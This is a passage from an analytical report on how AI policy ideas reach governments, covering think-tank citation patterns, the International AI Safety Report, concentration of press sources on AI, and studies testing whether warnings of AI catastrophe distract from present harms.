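The two explanations are hard to separate in a single case, since a central organisation may adopt an issue because one of these professionals has just joined it. They suggest different tactics for AI. On Carpenter's account, a small group worried about a neglected risk should try to win over a large, well-connected organisation before approaching a ministry. If Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right, the group should look for the few people who move between such organisations, and expect a new risk to have a better chance of adoption if it resembles the last one those people worked on.

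### Who cites whom

The largest study of what think tanks pass to government is *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (May 2026), a draft working paper by Kim, Furnas and Wang. They gathered about two million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021, produced by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies. They then traced which documents cited each other and which cited scientific research.

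Among the policy documents that government bodies cited, those that referred to a scientific publication came most often from think tanks, while those that did not usually came from other parts of government. The difference was especially large in Congress. A document counted as science-based if it cited at least one scientific paper, so the category includes superficial uses of research as well as careful ones. Still, the pattern suggests that think tanks first select much of the science that officials use.

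Committees in both houses of Congress were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks when Democrats were in control, and right-leaning ones when Republicans were. In the House, Democratic control also made committees less likely to cite right-leaning sources.

Think tanks mostly cited their own side too. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cited each other a little over twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The sample has 72 left-leaning think tanks and 49 right-leaning ones, but this explains little of the left's preference for its own side, since random citation would have produced a ratio of only about one and a half to one. Right-leaning think tanks favoured their own side more strongly than their ratio suggests, because they had fewer allies to cite. Over the period, left-leaning think tanks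 increasingly favoured their own side, while right-leaning ones showed no clear increase.

Documents that used scientific research were less partisan in what they cited, especially if the research was influential. The extra citations went mainly to non-ideological organisations such as RAND rather than to the other side. Kim and colleagues caution that the use of research may not be the cause, since less partisan subjects may attract more research.

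These results are only a rough guide to AI policy. The data cover all areas of policy and end in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. AI risks also may not divide neatly between left and right. Above all, the study measures citations rather than influence. A committee may cite a report to justify a decision it has already made, and a private briefing may leave no citation. Kim and colleagues also did not check whether think tanks described the science accurately.

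### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also get research summaries from people outside the think-tank world. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, participating governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular summary of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report serves the same basic purpose as a think-tank brief, but the people who produce it work under different rules.

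A think tank brief typically has one or a few authors. They and their managers choose the subject and decide who, if anyone, outside the organisation will check it. The 2026 Safety Report had more than 30 writers, who had full discretion over the contents. Specialists reviewed early drafts. A later draft went to senior researchers, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, civil-society organisations, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. With so many reviewers, a weak claim is less likely to survive than in most briefs. But the process is slow, and a think tank could publish several briefs on a new model before the next edition of the report.

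Briefs and the Safety Report differ most in how they treat remedies. A brief can recommend that a minister support a particular bill, while Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations in the Safety Report. They do describe ways of managing risks, such as safeguards and monitoring, so the report can still affect which solutions seem available.

The Safety Report is extensively reviewed but not comprehensive. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They kept eight kinds, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs. They explain that evidence about the frontier is especially uncertain and that other bodies, such as a new UN scientific panel, cover the broader concerns.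 This division of labour is sensible for someone who also reads those bodies' work, but a minister who reads only the Safety Report will learn much more about AI and cyberattacks than about discrimination.

The Safety Report is also not entirely separate from the think tanks. Its writers include people from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Demos, and its reviewers include RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It also shares people with the Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin sit on the Consensus's steering committee and have senior roles in the Safety Report, and Stephen Casper helped to write both. This overlap resembles the pattern that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found among disarmament campaigners. An official who notices that the two documents agree should not treat them as independent opinions,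 although the overlap does not make either one wrong.

### How selection and access combine

The risks that officials hear about depend both on what organisations choose to stress and on how much contact they have with officials. A simple sum shows how the two combine. A risk's exposure is each organisation's number of contacts with policymakers, multiplied by the share of its effort that it gives to that risk, added up over all organisations:

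exposure of a risk = Σ (contacts of each organisation × share it gives to that risk)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three organisations. The first has 80 contacts a year with policymakers and gives 70% of its effort to misuse and 30% to loss of control. The second has 15 contacts and works only on discrimination. The third has 5 and works only on jobs.

| Risk | Exposure with unequal contacts | Exposure if contacts were equal |
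|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 × 0.7 = 56 | about 23 |
| Loss of control | 80 × 0.3 = 24 | 10 |
| Discrimination | 15 × 1 = 15 | about 33 |
| Jobs | 5 × 1 = 5 | about 33 |

Misuse gets over eleven times as much exposure as jobs, even though nobody has compared how serious the two risks are. Small changes at the largest organisation also affect exposure more than anything the smallest one does. If that organisation moved a tenth of its effort from loss of control to misuse, it would shift eight units of exposure, more than the jobs group has in total.

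Giving each organisation the same number of contacts would not necessarily be fairer. If the jobs group split into two organisations and all four organisations then had 25 contacts each, jobs would get half of the total exposure, even though the risk had not changed. To decide on the right distribution, somebody would have to judge how likely and harmful each risk is.

The sum also gives every contact equal weight. An hour with a minister probably matters more than an email to a junior adviser, and the fifth briefing on a subject probably matters less than the first. It also matters whether the recipient already works on the subject. If 50 of the 56 contacts about misuse went to officials who were already working on it, as Hall and Deardorff would expect, only six would reach anyone new. Discrimination could then reach more new people, provided that at least seven of its 15 contacts were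 with people who had not been working on it.

Most importantly, the sum leaves out policymakers' choice of whom to hear. The first organisation may have 80 contacts because ministers were already worried about misuse and kept inviting it back. Kim and colleagues' study of congressional citations gives some support to this explanation, since committees cited different think tanks depending on which party was in control.

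## Which organisations and experts does the press quote on AI?

AI policy organisations can also reach policymakers through the news, but most rarely appear in it. Journalists writing about AI tend to quote the same few people, many of whom work for companies that build it. The most detailed counts of who gets quoted date from before ChatGPT, and they are more informative about individual experts than about organisations.

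### British coverage in 2018

*An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. *Making Robots Public* (Wolfson College, Cambridge, 2019) lists them as the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph*, Mail Online, HuffPost and the British edition of *Wired*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry. About 33% of the sources came from industry, most of them chief executives or other senior managers, and 17% were academics. Industry sources outnumbered government sources by six to one.

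The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the 33% as a share of articles, but Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives it as a share of unique sources. If Nielsen is right, and each person counts only once, the figure may understate how often readers heard from a few famous executives. Elon Musk alone came up in 12% of the articles.

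It is also natural for a reporter covering a phone launch to quote the manufacturer. The overall share doesn't show who was quoted in articles about regulating AI, which would matter more to a legislator. Still, Nielsen describes Canadian research that found a similar pattern, with journalists covering AI more as business than as science and quoting very few critical voices.

### Academics with company jobs

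The academics who appear in news about AI often work for industry. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used Google Scholar to find people with university email addresses who listed AI, machine learning or a similar field as their speciality. They selected the 150 most cited in the United States and the 150 most cited in the UK, but later dropped one British scholar whose data were unreliable. They then counted how often each name appeared alongside AI keywords in 80 American or 34 British news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019. They left out Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954.

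Ten scholars received 76.9% of the mentions in the British sample, and ten received 70% in the American sample. Most of the other scholars received none.

Across both countries, 16% of the scholars had paid work at a for-profit company, and these scholars received 64.8% of the mentions. On average, they were mentioned about eight times as often as other scholars in the UK and about eleven times as often in the US. Using a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as length of career, Brennen and colleagues estimate that they were mentioned 35 times as often in the UK and 21 times as often in the US. These estimates are very rough, with standard errors that imply 95% confidence intervals of about 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US.

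The result is uncertain partly because it depends on so few people. Only twelve scholars had more than 30 mentions, and nine of those had strong industry ties. The figures on women also depend on a few people. Eight women received 11.4% of the mentions in the American sample, while ten received 1.4% in the British sample, and one well-known researcher could account for the difference.

A company job may bring a scholar to reporters' attention, but companies also like to hire scholars who are already famous. Brennen and colleagues acknowledge this second explanation, which is hard to rule out because they recorded where people worked in 2019 but counted mentions over 39 years. If reporters had quoted a professor for two decades before Google hired her in 2018, all of her mentions would count as industry ones. Some people in the sample may be academics only in a loose sense. Brennen and colleagues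 note that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had an academic email address on Google Scholar, though reporters presumably quote him as the head of a company.

We also don't know how much working for a company changes what a scholar tells reporters. It probably makes some difference, since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers.

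### How concentrated is the coverage?

Economists use the Gini coefficient to express inequality as a single number, usually for incomes, and it works equally well for news mentions. Imagine lining up the scholars from the least mentioned to the most mentioned, then walking along the line and adding up the share of all mentions that they have had so far. Plotting this running total against the share of scholars passed gives the Lorenz curve. If everyone had the same number of mentions, the curve would be a straight diagonal with an area of one half beneath it. The more unequal the mentions, the further the curve sags and the smaller the area. The coefficient is

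G = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)

so it is 0 when everyone has an equal share, and close to 1 when one person has everything.

The shares that Brennen and colleagues published are enough to work out a minimum for the American sample.

| American scholars | Number | Share of scholars | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mentions | 84 | 56% | 0% |
| Some mentions, but outside the top ten | 56 | 37.3% | 30% |
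| Ten most mentioned | 10 | 6.7% | 70% |

Suppose that everyone within a row had the same number of mentions. The curve would then stay at zero for the first 56% of scholars, rise in a straight line to 30% of mentions, and climb steeply to 100% over the last ten people. The area under the middle stretch is a triangle, ½ × 0.373 × 0.30 = 0.056. Under the last stretch it is 0.067 × (0.30 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.043. Together they make 0.099, so

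G = 1 − 2 × 0.099 ≈ 0.80

The scholars within each of the lower two rows actually had different numbers of mentions. This lowers the curve and raises the coefficient, so 0.80 is a lower bound. The same calculation for the UK, where 92 of the 149 scholars had no mentions, gives a lower bound of 0.84.

For comparison, the Gini coefficient for incomes in the United States is usually between 0.4 and 0.5. But few people would want reporters to quote 150 scholars equally often, and some in the sample were biologists or physicists who merely used AI in their research. A fairer test is whether reporters mentioned the most respected scholars in the field most often. The ten most cited Americans had 20.2% of the sample's academic citations but only 3.6% of its news mentions, and the model showed no significant relationship between citations and mentions. But citations are a poor measure of who understands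 AI, since textbook writers and physicists who work in teams of hundreds collect a great many. So reporters may have chosen the right people, but they don't seem to have chosen them for their academic standing.

### Why reporters return to the same people

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 British technology journalists, and their accounts explain much of this. A reporter on a deadline needs a usable quotation within hours. Someone who has supplied one before will probably do so again, while a new source takes time to find and may say nothing worth printing. One journalist said that broadcasters who find a person with "a plausible manner" keep going back to them, perhaps for too long. Some reporters at tabloids and online outlets must also meet web traffic targets, another reason to stay with what has worked.

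Companies make themselves easy to quote. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some interviewees strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others regularly wrote them that way. Many university press offices cannot match what the large technology companies send out. Newspapers have also cut specialist reporters, and generalists who rarely cover AI are less likely to know which professor to call. Outlets short of money may welcome outside help, including grants for AI reporting.

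Journalists also copy from each other. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material that somebody else had gathered, and called this "bridging the line with stealing". One interview can therefore put an expert in several newspapers, and each appearance makes her easier for other reporters to find.

Habit alone could produce very unequal coverage. Suppose reporters have quoted two equally good experts once each, and each later reporter picks one of them with a probability proportional to how often that expert has already been quoted. Whoever gets the next quotation then has a two-thirds chance of getting the one after it. If this continues, there is an even chance that one expert will end up with more than three-quarters of all the quotations. Someone who saw only the totals might easily think reporters had recognised the better expert.

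The press has these habits on other subjects too. *Diversity in the News?* (2016) covers 8,692 appearances by interest groups in two leading newspapers in each of the UK, Spain and Denmark. A few groups got most of the attention in all three countries, and attention was most concentrated in Spain. Economic groups, such as trade unions, business associations and professional bodies, appeared more often than groups of citizens. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that reporters come to share a view of which sources are important and prefer those with a recognised place in politics. In AI policy, that would favour a trade association of software companies over a group for people whom a benefits algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud.

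### Money, expertise and the government's agenda

If reporters prefer insiders, the press is a poor substitute for contacts in government. *An Effective ‘Weapon’ for the Weak?* (Vesa, Poutanen and colleagues, 2020) calls seeking direct access an inside strategy, and applying pressure through the media and the public an outside strategy. In *The Myth of the Outside Strategy* (2006), the political scientist Trevor Thrall disputed the idea that the outside strategy is the one for groups without direct access. His is one of several studies that Vesa and colleagues cite for the finding that journalists quote well-resourced groups more often. Such groups can afford professional press staff, and their political standing makes their opinions more newsworthy.

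Thrall later found that news coverage of human-rights organisations was extremely concentrated. Stecuła and Thrall (2014), in *New media, old problems in human rights*, followed 257 of these organisations from 2010 to 2012. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Oxfam received half of the coverage, and the top 26 organisations received 91%. The calculation used for the AI scholars gives a Gini coefficient of at least 0.85 for this coverage. Stecuła and Thrall also found that groups got little attention until their budgets reached about $10 million a year.

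That threshold should worry a small AI policy organisation, though it may not apply exactly to AI. Famous organisations attract donations and reporters, so an extra million dollars would not necessarily bring more coverage. A technology reporter may also ring a computer scientist regardless of how rich her employer is. But think tanks have struggled to get noticed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy* describes a study by Andrew Rich and Kent Weaver of news coverage of 51 American think tanks. The number of American think tanks had grown from fewer than 70 to more than 300 in three decades, and most stayed largely out of public view.

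Expertise also helps organisations get press coverage. *Do think tanks generate media attention on issues they care about?* (Gromping and Halpin, 2021) analysed news coverage of 62 Australian think tanks in 19 policy areas. Think tanks tended to get more coverage in the areas where they had invested in research. So reporters writing about how AI models are tested may well call an organisation that has spent years studying it, even if they ignore that organisation on everything else.

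However, Gromping and Halpin found that think tanks got still more coverage when their expertise matched issues the government was already working on. A think tank with a long record on AI and biological weapons would probably get the most coverage in the month ministers announced a biosecurity plan. This makes think tanks' influence on government harder to detect, because reporters may be looking for experts on whatever ministers are already discussing.

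### Newer counts

AI has become a much bigger story since these studies of experts and interest groups. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets across 37 markets. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies, and Anthropic had 4%. Of the coverage of industry leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman had 33%, Musk 27% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4%. Chief executives made up 43% of the main groups of commentators.

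Anthropic presents itself as the company most concerned with safety, so its small share suggests that talking about risk doesn't by itself get a company much attention. OpenAI's lead is probably due more to ChatGPT, which featured in 36% of the coverage.

Carma sells media monitoring, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. It also measures share of coverage rather than share of quotations, so an article about a lawsuit against OpenAI adds to OpenAI's total even if the reporter quotes only the people suing it. The difference between Carma's 43% and the 33% from 2018 isn't evidence that industry's voice has grown, because the two studies counted different things in different countries.

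Carma's shares compare companies with each other, so they don't measure how often reporters quote bodies such as the Center for AI Safety or the American Civil Liberties Union. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose a list of AI policy organisations in advance, including obscure ones, and count quotations and opinion articles rather than mentions. She would also have to separate articles about policy from articles about products, and check which subjects the large think tanks were quoted on, since a newspaper that quotes RAND every week may be quoting it on Ukraine rather than AI.

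### Newsletters, podcasts and social media

An organisation no longer needs an editor's approval to reach a large audience. DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025), in *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies*, describe how American think tanks used to send press releases to a manageable number of outlets, whose editors decided what the public should hear about. They argue that this system has collapsed. Recommendation algorithms, popular accounts and creators with devoted followings, together with their audiences, now decide much of what people see. DiResta and Kleinfeld cite Pew Research Center surveys showing that the share of Americans who followed the news regularly fell from 51% in 2016 to 38% in 2022. Only 17% had paid for news in the past year, so a paywalled newspaper article reaches a fairly small and well-educated group.

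Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built a large readership for their scepticism about AI with their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. Podcasts often last one to three hours, which leaves room for a technical argument that a newspaper would cut to a sentence. People at AI companies can use newsletters and podcasts too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes the long-running newsletter *Import AI*.

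DiResta and Kleinfeld think that expert institutions are mostly bad at reaching online audiences. These audiences trust people who seem spontaneous and who reply to them, while experts have spent their careers learning to sound formal and stay on message. Many institutions post a video and then don't respond to viewers. Talkative individuals may therefore gain more access to these audiences than organisations do. DiResta and Kleinfeld suggest that institutions train willing experts, hire small teams to turn reports into videos, and build lasting relationships with creators who already have an audience. This costs money, so it might help large organisations most.

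Figures on human rights organisations support that suspicion. Stecuła and Thrall found that the top tenth had 92% of the Twitter followers, 90% of the YouTube views and 81% of the Facebook likes, which is about as concentrated as the news coverage. They describe one exception, a small charity called Invisible Children, whose 2012 video about the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony got almost 100 million views. Human Rights Watch, which is far better known, had released its own video about Kony in 2010, and four years later it had about 60,000 views.

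Those figures are from 2012, before TikTok existed. DiResta and Kleinfeld note that TikTok mostly promotes whatever it predicts a user will enjoy and gives little weight to which accounts the user follows. That makes having many followers less of an advantage, and a small AI group could reach millions with a single video. Attention might still be just as concentrated in any given week, but on different accounts from one week to the next. One week of attention may not do much for an organisation that needs an official to remember its name.

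Social media may help small groups get their subject into the news, but not get themselves quoted. Vesa and colleagues surveyed 1,127 Finnish interest groups and counted how often each appeared in two leading newspapers. Among groups with few resources, those that used digital media more had more success in influencing which topics the news covered, but they did not appear in it more often. Groups with larger press teams that published blogs did better on both measures. Traditional methods of influencing the news remained more effective than digital ones. These are correlations, and groups that are good at social media may be good at other things too. But they suggest that a small charity could make voice-cloning fraud a talking point online and still see reporters quote a better-known organisation, which would be a success if the charity mainly wanted the government to notice fraud.

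DiResta and Kleinfeld cite an estimate by the consultancy Bain that about 60% of searches for information now end with the user reading an AI-written summary without clicking a link. A think tank's research might shape such a summary without the reader learning who did the work.

Not every AI policy organisation needs a mass audience. DiResta and Kleinfeld accept that reports, opinion articles and private meetings still work for a technical issue that the public has not yet noticed. An institute that wants a ministry to adopt a particular test for AI models may need only one article, if the right official reads it. But DiResta and Kleinfeld warn that a technical subject can quickly become a public fight. In 2025 a few weeks of misleading claims on social media helped justify dismantling the US Agency for International Development, and its defenders had no network of creators ready to answer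 them. An AI policy organisation that waits for a similar fight before it looks for an audience will probably be too late.

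## Which AI risks does the news cover, and do warnings of catastrophe displace other harms?

Between 2022 and 2024, news articles about the harms of AI dealt mostly with jobs, inequality and power, and with people who misuse the technology. Only about one in fourteen mentioned human extinction or loss of control. Many critics nonetheless think that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Experiments have found little sign that these warnings make individuals worry less about present harms, but they could not test the effect on newspapers, committees or funders.

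### What reporters write about

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured which risks get covered in 31,252 English-language articles, published by 115 news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The articles came from searching a database of online news for 40 terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, then picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised each harm in a sentence and sorted the summaries into the seven domains of the MIT repository. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles and none in the rest, about 60% of the sample.

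| Risk domain | Share of the articles that reported a harm |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.1% |
| Malicious actors | 33.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.1% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.0% |
| Privacy and security | 14.9% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.3% |

These shares come from the six countries' combined totals. They add up to about 150% because one article can report several kinds of harm. The ranking depends partly on how much each domain covers. Socioeconomic and environmental harm has six subdivisions, from job losses to races between developers, while human-computer interaction has two.

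Allaham and colleagues checked the model against 300 summaries they had sorted by hand. Its F1 score was 0.90, where 1 means perfect sorting and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Its lowest score was 0.76, on human-computer interaction.

A bigger weakness is that they could retrieve only 17.5% of the 178,172 articles on their list, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Among the articles that reported harms, 836 came from *Forbes* and only 26 from *The Economist*. Ministers' offices can presumably afford subscriptions, so the sample is a better guide to what the public can read for free than to what policymakers read.

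### Differences between countries

American sites supplied 64.5% of the articles that reported harms, so the overall ranking mostly reflects American coverage. Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranked first in the United States and South Africa, but misuse by malicious actors ranked first in the UK, India, Australia and Israel. The share of articles on socioeconomic and environmental harm ranged from 44.7% in South Africa to 25.2% in Israel, and the share on discrimination ranged from 25.9% in Israel to 15.5% in India. Privacy was the only domain in which the countries did not differ significantly.

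Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East might explain why South African and Israeli sites wrote more about discrimination. The difference could also reflect the editorial choices of one outlet in each country, since 148 of the 206 South African articles came from the *Daily Maverick* and 190 of the 266 Israeli ones came from the *Jerusalem Post*.

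### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues also compared American sites by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. On right-leaning sites, 43.1% of the articles covered misuse, 36.1% covered discrimination and toxicity, and 25.7% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm. On left-leaning sites, socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most covered at 36.7%, but misuse was only half a point behind, a difference of about five articles in nearly a thousand.

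Right-leaning sites wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, which covered it in 24.9% of articles. In British coverage from 2018, Brennen and Nielsen had found that it was left-leaning outlets that stressed it. But right- and left-leaning American sites often described different victims. Right-leaning ones complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots trained on Wikipedia might be biased against conservatives. Left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error when she was eight months pregnant.

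The same thing happened with misuse. Some right-leaning sites feared that the government would "make AI woke", while some left-leaning sites feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda. A legislator who knew only that her constituents were reading about AI and discrimination would not know what they wanted her to do about it.

### How much coverage concerns catastrophe?

The MIT domains mix catastrophic risks with lesser ones, but the same three researchers counted existential risks separately in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of 16,312 articles about AI's harms from 27 countries. Existential risks, which here include human extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.2% of the articles. Societal risks, such as economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as bias and breaches of privacy, in 32.9%. Environmental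 risks appeared in only 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

These figures are rougher than those for the six countries. GPT-4o's overall F1 score was only 0.60, so the researchers kept just the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human readers identified. If GPT-4o missed 30% of the articles on existential risks and wrongly included no others, the true share would be about 10%.

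The model instructions that Allaham and colleagues published with the six-country study define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong definition. If the researchers used the same wording for the 27 countries, the count of existential risks is even less reliable.

Swedish opinion pages also gave more space to present harms. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three academics judged whether risk was central to each piece's argument. They classed 31 pieces as about short-term risks, meaning concrete problems that exist now or soon will, and 11 as about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical or existential ones. The other 32 had no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's release, pieces on short-term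 risks increased much more than pieces on long-term ones.

One professor, a mathematician, wrote four of the 11 Swedish opinion pieces on long-term risks such as extinction. Politicians, campaigning organisations and academic computer scientists wrote none of them.

On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published one of the long-term pieces, which accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the newspaper ran a piece whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second piece, also worked on the Swedish study, but only the other readers classified her articles.

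### The argument that catastrophe displaces other harms

Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had already made a complaint like Johansson's, that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. The complaint became much more common in 2023, after leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That June, a *Nature* editorial concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial).

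The critics' arguments are stronger together than separately. Like Hilgartner and Bosk, they start from the fact that attention is limited, which favours a dramatic risk such as extinction over a faulty benefits algorithm. Blake Richards and his co-authors point out in the magazine *Noema* that people also copy each other in deciding what to attend to. Once extinction dominates the debate, ministers start to consult different people. *Nature*'s editors argued that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of AI's risks and how to regulate them.

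Companies have reason to welcome a focus on catastrophe, because a rule about future superintelligence costs them little today, while a rule about biased hiring software would affect products they already sell. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that warnings of extinction also help companies look responsible and help politicians avoid blame for failing to deal with present problems.

Someone could believe that AI may one day cause human extinction and still object to warnings about it if those warnings do little to reduce the danger and leave people whom AI is already harming with less help.

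Warnings of catastrophe could also limit which remedies governments consider. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They argue that people who warn of extinction favour centralised control, which leaves less room for other approaches. But they make a similar complaint about the other two camps, since accelerationists like Andreessen reject regulation and some critics of present harms regard reform as futile. They read only one text from each camp and did not check whether any government had narrowed its options.

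### Do warnings of extinction make people worry less about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

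Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. On a ten-point version of the question, also asked in June, their ratings were 0.31 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

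The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
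| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they tested dozens of hypotheses, and some would have looked true by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance and gives some support to the idea of displacement. But the larger experiment in June found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of much more than 0.2 points on that ten-point scale is unlikely. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, perhaps because half of the May participants were British, or because each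 of them rated only one present harm while the June participants rated them all.

Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. All of them work for campaigning, communications or policy organisations and want the public to be more involved in AI policy, so they had little reason to understate the effect of these warnings if they had worked.

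### Testing the argument premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues restate the displacement argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

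Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry about AI and the almost eightfold growth in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion. Executives were already powerful, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down risks. Companies also have commercial reasons to deal with present harms. In February 2024, for instance, Google's chief executive called biased images from Gemini "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.

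California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some distraction is possible. A company could talk vaguely about future systems while playing down the harm its products do now. A regulator with a small staff might also have to choose between remedies, since removing biased material from training data might reduce discrimination but not existential risk.

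Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the analysis does not come from a neutral party. It is strongest on investment, where critics do need to show that warnings of extinction, rather than ChatGPT, brought in the money. It is less convincing on politicians. California's legislators debated the catastrophic-risk bill for months before Newsom vetoed it, and the list of laws he signed doesn't show what they would otherwise have done with that time. Swoboda and colleagues answer the critics' simplest point, that attention is limited, only by saying that it is not always zero-sum, which is true but leaves open how often it is.

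### Why people's worries cannot settle the question

Hoes describes her results cautiously, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

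The experiments can't show that much, because they measured concern, which people don't have to divide between harms. A participant can rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. A reader may stay just as worried about facial recognition while her newspaper halves its coverage of it. If coverage stayed low for a year, she might worry less, as research on agenda-setting would predict, but an experiment with five headlines and an immediate questionnaire would not detect this.

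Displacement is easy to misread, even with good records of what institutions did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee held six hearings on AI last year, all on present harms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it holds twelve, four on catastrophic risks and eight on present harms. The share of hearings on present harms has fallen from all to two-thirds, but their number has risen by two, which hardly looks like displacement. But if growing use of chatbots would have led the committee to hold eleven hearings on present harms without the warning, then the warning displaced three of them.

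The same difficulty applies to grants. Swoboda and colleagues point out that funding for AI ethics organisations continued after the warnings of 2023, but those organisations might have received more if the warnings had not been made. A grant to an institute that studies human extinction risk takes money from a civil-rights group only if the funder would otherwise have supported that group.

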